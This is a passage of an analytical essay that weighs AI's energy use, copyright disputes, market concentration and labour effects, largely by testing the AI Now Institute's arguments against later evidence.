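In its November 2026 outlook, the agency projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI responsible for roughly three-quarters of the growth. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, and that coal will supply nearly half for AI data centres in China. Since emissions will rise by less than electricity use, each unit of electricity should become somewhat cleaner. The added emissions will still warm the climate for everyone, including people who never use a chatbot.

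Efficiency gains have not stopped this growth. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and a simple text query now uses very little. But people use AI far more than before, and making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query.

The strain on power grids is concentrated in a few places. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA is tracking 93 large AI data centres with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand. Running at full capacity for a year, they would use nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centres did in 2025. Developers will not build all the planned projects, but Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), names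 Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where they far exceed what the grid can now support.

Whether a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills depends largely on who pays for new power lines and power stations. The IEA argues that a data centre can lower prices where there is spare capacity, because it spreads fixed costs over more sales. Where supply is tight, it can raise them. Regulators can charge data centres for the upgrades they cause, so higher household bills result more from policy than from AI itself.

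Opposition has grown anyway. More than 230 environmental groups wrote to the US Congress in late 2025 about the threat from AI and data centres, and some communities want moratoria. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley responds by comparing AI with other industries. Taft suspects that this misses why people are angry: they accept the water used to make a burger or a T-shirt because they want those things, but many don't think AI is worth the water, however little it uses.

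### Minerals

Most cobalt, like the lithium from the Silver Peak mine that Crawford describes, goes into batteries for cars and electronic devices. Data centres do need copper for cables and power equipment, and some specialised metals. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres' demand in 2030 would equal about 2% of today's world copper use, but over 10% of today's supply of gallium, a metal used in electronics. These figures cover all data centres, so AI's share is lower.

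### Text, images and art

Critics object that companies took text, images and art without asking or paying, then sold products that can compete with the people whose work they took. Unlike pumping water from an aquifer, copying a picture leaves the original in place, but an illustrator may still lose commissions to an image generator trained on her work.

American AI companies rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. The companies argue that a model learns patterns from a book and does not replace it.

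Two federal judges in California accepted this defence in June 2025, with reservations. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train on books, and could buy printed copies and scan them, but could not build a permanent library from pirated ones. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the writers suing it had offered little evidence of harm to their sales. He warned that such training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

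Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims got final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, before legal fees. The settlement paid for the piracy, not for training on the books. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic would have owed the writers nothing if it had bought a second-hand copy of each book and scanned it for training.

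In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it trained a rival search tool on them. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains open. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, as the Authors Alliance noted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

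A court victory for the companies would not refute the critics, who object to the terms of the exchange whether or not they are legal. Their case is strongest for illustrators, translators and others whose work a model can replace. It is weaker for people whose old forum posts were a tiny part of the training data, since they have lost nothing obvious and may find the chatbot useful. So far, payment has depended more on legal and bargaining power than on how much people lost. OpenAI has bought licences from large publishers such as News Corp, and Anthropic's settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. Copyright does even less for the people in the police mugshots that Crawford wrote about, because people rarely own the copyright in photographs of themselves.

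## Does AI concentrate power in a few companies?

Unlike News Corp, an illustrator can't bargain with OpenAI. The AI Now Institute's landscape reports cover the AI companies' side of such deals and why so few companies get to set the terms. The reports claim that AI start-ups depend on Big Tech and that a small number of companies control AI. A start-up that outgrew its backers would weaken the first claim but not the second, and something close to that has happened.

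### Barnacles on the hull

Several of the institute's staff were advising the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A few months later, the institute's directors argued in *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) that three advantages would help Big Tech profit from AI. Companies that track people's behaviour most widely have better data for building consumer products. Only a handful of companies run their own large data centres, so everybody else has to rent compute from them. And US politicians treat AI companies as assets in a race with China, so they are reluctant to restrain the industry.

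Each advantage helps to maintain the others. A company with its own data centres can train larger models, put them into products that people already use, collect more data from those people and spend the profits on more chips. Regulators could interrupt this cycle, but the race with China gives them a reason not to. Kak and Myers West therefore call AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The start-ups rent servers from the large companies and compete to be bought by them. The large companies can also withhold services from customers who compete with them. Kak and Myers West cite a report that Microsoft threatened to restrict access to Bing search data for customers developing potential rivals to GPT-4.

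Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, add that the companies renting out compute, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, gain even if the AI boom fails. If compute stays scarce, they profit from owning it. If models become cheap, people use them more, often inside software that Big Tech already controls. When a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused the chipmaker Nvidia's share price to fall nearly 17% in January 2025, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. If demand collapses, the AI Now Institute expects Big Tech to drop some leases and switch some data centres to ordinary computing, while utilities and their customers pay for unneeded power stations.

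### Who owns the chips

The claim about compute has held up best. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and that around three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed. The other large owners rely mostly on chips from Nvidia, a powerful supplier.

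OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the three AI developers using the most compute at the end of 2025, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but they owned very little of the compute they used. OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

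FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the investors in these partnerships had obtained shares in the start-ups or in their revenue, along with rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The start-ups had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder to switch providers and give the investor sensitive information about a competitor. They did not conclude that the deals were illegal.

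The roughly $8 billion Amazon had put into Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), before Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. But Amazon holds convertible notes and non-voting shares, which gave it a large part of the gains without control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from Anthropic's share-offering documents that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

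Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has loosened too. The AI Now Institute thought Microsoft could effectively block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. In October 2025 Microsoft agreed to the conversion. It received a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

AI labs can now rent compute from more companies, including SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic and also rents compute to it. The labs are also starting to build their own data centres. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writes that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers", the industry's word for the largest data centre operators. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. By Mowshowitz's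 count, Anthropic's commitments come to roughly $800 billion, or twenty years of spending at its third-quarter rate. A cloud company that has built data centres to meet such commitments now depends on Anthropic's success, just as Anthropic depends on the company for compute.

### Challengers and imitators

Kak and Myers West's rule that start-ups compete to be bought fits Inflection, which lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. It doesn't fit OpenAI or Anthropic, which lead the field and haven't been bought. They also took the lead without Big Tech's records of what people click on and buy. Meta has some of the richest behavioural data in the world, but its models are behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Data now looks like the weakest of the three advantages in the 2023 report.

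All of this evidence concerns dependence on Big Tech. It is a much weaker answer to the charge of concentration, because two very large companies have joined a short list. Brennan and colleagues named six key players in 2025: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. All six were still key players in late 2026, although xAI had become part of SpaceX.

Imitation by competitors is better evidence against concentration. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best are only months behind the leading American ones. A company that charged monopoly prices for last year's model would lose its customers. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024.

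The AI Now Institute replies that work on frontier models still takes enormous compute, and that DeepSeek was widely believed to have trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, imitators can hold down the price of older models but would struggle to take the lead, so they have little effect on who decides what the most capable systems will be. They also don't threaten the companies that rent out compute, which earn money whichever model a customer runs on their servers.

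### Courts and statehouses

Brennan and colleagues had high hopes for the antitrust cases against Google and Meta, but both went badly for the government. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the government asked him to make it sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, but he restricted Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He reasoned partly that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Two months later Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not shown that the company still had a monopoly, now that TikTok and YouTube compete for the same users. Both cases went to appeal.

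During the Google case, OpenAI offered to buy Chrome, which Brennan and colleagues took as proof that AI start-ups cannot reach customers without Big Tech. But ChatGPT reached about a billion users without OpenAI owning Chrome. Mehta's view that the start-ups were real competitors looks better on this point. His ruling still let Google keep its browser, search engine and phone software, and Google can put its own AI into all of them.

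The companies' political power is clearest in the American states. At least 32 of them offer tax breaks to data centres, according to the AI Now Institute, and Indiana's can last fifty years. Virginia legislators proposed protections for residents in 2025, but only one data centre bill passed, and the governor vetoed it. The institute also quotes a Microsoft executive who could not recall choosing any site because of tax incentives. Few places suit data centres well, so some states may be giving tax breaks to companies that would have built there anyway.

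Politicians have since become bolder. In October 2026 New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres at an assembly that the AI Now Institute co-hosted, according to the institute's *Press Archives*. The institute's 2026 publications include a guide for states and cities that want to stop data centre expansion. Its view of power does not seem to have changed, as Kak was still describing consolidation among tech monopolies and a "slow bailout" of AI companies by the public that October.

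### "Even on the horizon"

In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that no profit-making uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon". They pointed out that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion in a year and OpenAI had lost $5 billion. Sixteen months later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz calls it profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also reported an $80 billion accounting loss, because its rising share price increased the value of notes it had issued to investors.

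OpenAI is still losing money, with a reported adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That doesn't support the claim about uses, because a company can lose money overall while many of its products make money. But the losses are consistent with the institute's broader worry that the boom could end badly.

Big Tech could plausibly lose a fortune in an AI crash and still come out further ahead of everyone else. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares this to the railroads and warns that dominant companies could absorb failing rivals unless regulators act first. But the AI Now Institute's phrase "the house always wins" is too strong, because these companies are taking large risks. Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in the third quarter and made about $18 billion in operating income, according to Parekh (2026),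 in *'The Gang's All Here' in AI*. But Amazon was spending so much on construction that its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion, and Google had just lost about half a trillion dollars of market value over its own spending.

The institute has also had trouble predicting capability. Brennan and colleagues wrote that in many cases AI systems "fail profoundly at even basic tasks" in real use. The Remote Labor Index tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. In October 2025 the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%, and in the same month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Performance is still uneven. When Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work that November, none completed any of them to the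 standard it expects of its employees. But that is a high standard, and the tasks these systems fail at are no longer basic.

### If the technology works

Brennan and colleagues say their argument is true "whether or not the technology even works well". This is only partly right.

Some of their arguments are weaker if AI works well. These include the claims that governments are subsidising a product with little use, that officials use AI as cover for cutting services, and that society should build other things instead. The same is true of their criticism of AI's errors. New York City's chatbot for residents, built on Microsoft's AI, told one user that an employer could legally fire someone for complaining of sexual harassment, but a better model would make fewer such mistakes.

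The AI Now Institute recounts that Microsoft then refused to disclose the chatbot's training data, and that a city official told the council it was up to the vendor to say whether the tool was effective. A better model would not fix this, because it could still give residents wrong answers and the city still couldn't check the system.

Other parts of the case grow stronger as AI improves. The US government sued RealPage in 2024 over software that collects confidential rent data from landlords and recommends what to charge for more than three million homes. If such software improves, tenants pay more. Amazon's system for counting warehouse workers' minutes off task becomes more oppressive as it becomes more accurate. Who owns the compute also matters more as AI becomes able to do more work.

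Brennan and colleagues summarise such examples by saying that AI is "predominantly used on us, not by us". That is hard to reconcile with the billion people who have chosen to use ChatGPT, but the number of users doesn't show how much AI affects them. Someone may ask a chatbot for recipes every day and go through a tenant-screening system only once, but that screening can prevent them from renting a home.

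### Who gets the gains?

The AI Now Institute asserts that the benefits of AI go "to companies, not to workers or the public at large". Its historical argument is better than this slogan. Factories automated rapidly around the Second World War, but strong unions and federal policy helped workers get higher wages as a result. Those protections are much weaker now. Klarna, a payments company, boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 people, and had cut its headcount by 38% by 2025. It resumed hiring people for customer service after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered.

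Employment studies published in 2026 partly support the claim. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something besides AI contributed. Young people trying to enter certain jobs seem to be losing out, but the evidence doesn't extend to workers in general, and headcounts can't show whether those who kept their jobs got any of the gains.

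The public has clearly benefited as users. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month, and the average was $98. From this they estimated that it was worth $97 billion to US users in 2024 beyond what those users paid. AI companies' US revenue from it was about $7 billion. People answer hypothetical questions about money unreliably, and investors were subsidising the prices. But even a quarter of that estimate would be more than three times the companies' revenue.

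AI users get most of the value of AI, which is normal for new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, because competitors copied the innovations and drove prices down. AI users will keep getting most of the value only if competitors keep doing this, so the imitators and the antitrust cases matter more than the current split. Consumers' gains also don't compensate illustrators whose work a model replaces.

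### The institute's remedies

Kak and Myers West mostly wanted regulators to act. Besides antitrust action and bans, they called for legal limits on collecting data and tougher reviews of mergers. They distrusted audits, the most popular policy, because audits leave outsiders to find the harm after a company has caused it.

By 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, Brennan and colleagues put more faith in popular movements and called worker organising the "clearest path" to protection. They still wanted bans, independent testing, and regulators who would make companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. Kak again called for regulation after Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion over harm to children. She said in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that fines come too late and that rules should address the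 business model.

Limits on data would protect privacy but do little about concentration, since the leading start-ups never had Big Tech's behavioural data. Kak and Myers West themselves warn that a careless privacy rule can help Google by cutting off its competitors' data but not its own. Antitrust action against the cloud companies would address dependence on them but might make OpenAI and Anthropic more powerful. Bans work regardless of who leads the industry. A ban on using shared confidential data to set rents, for example, applies whichever company's model a landlord uses.

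Worker organising has had successes. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital group, stopped the rollout of software that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. But the nurses won because the hospital could not run without them and the software was bad. As AI improves, fewer workers will have that leverage, so organising, the remedy the institute trusts most, will become less effective in the offices where employers have the most to gain from replacing people.
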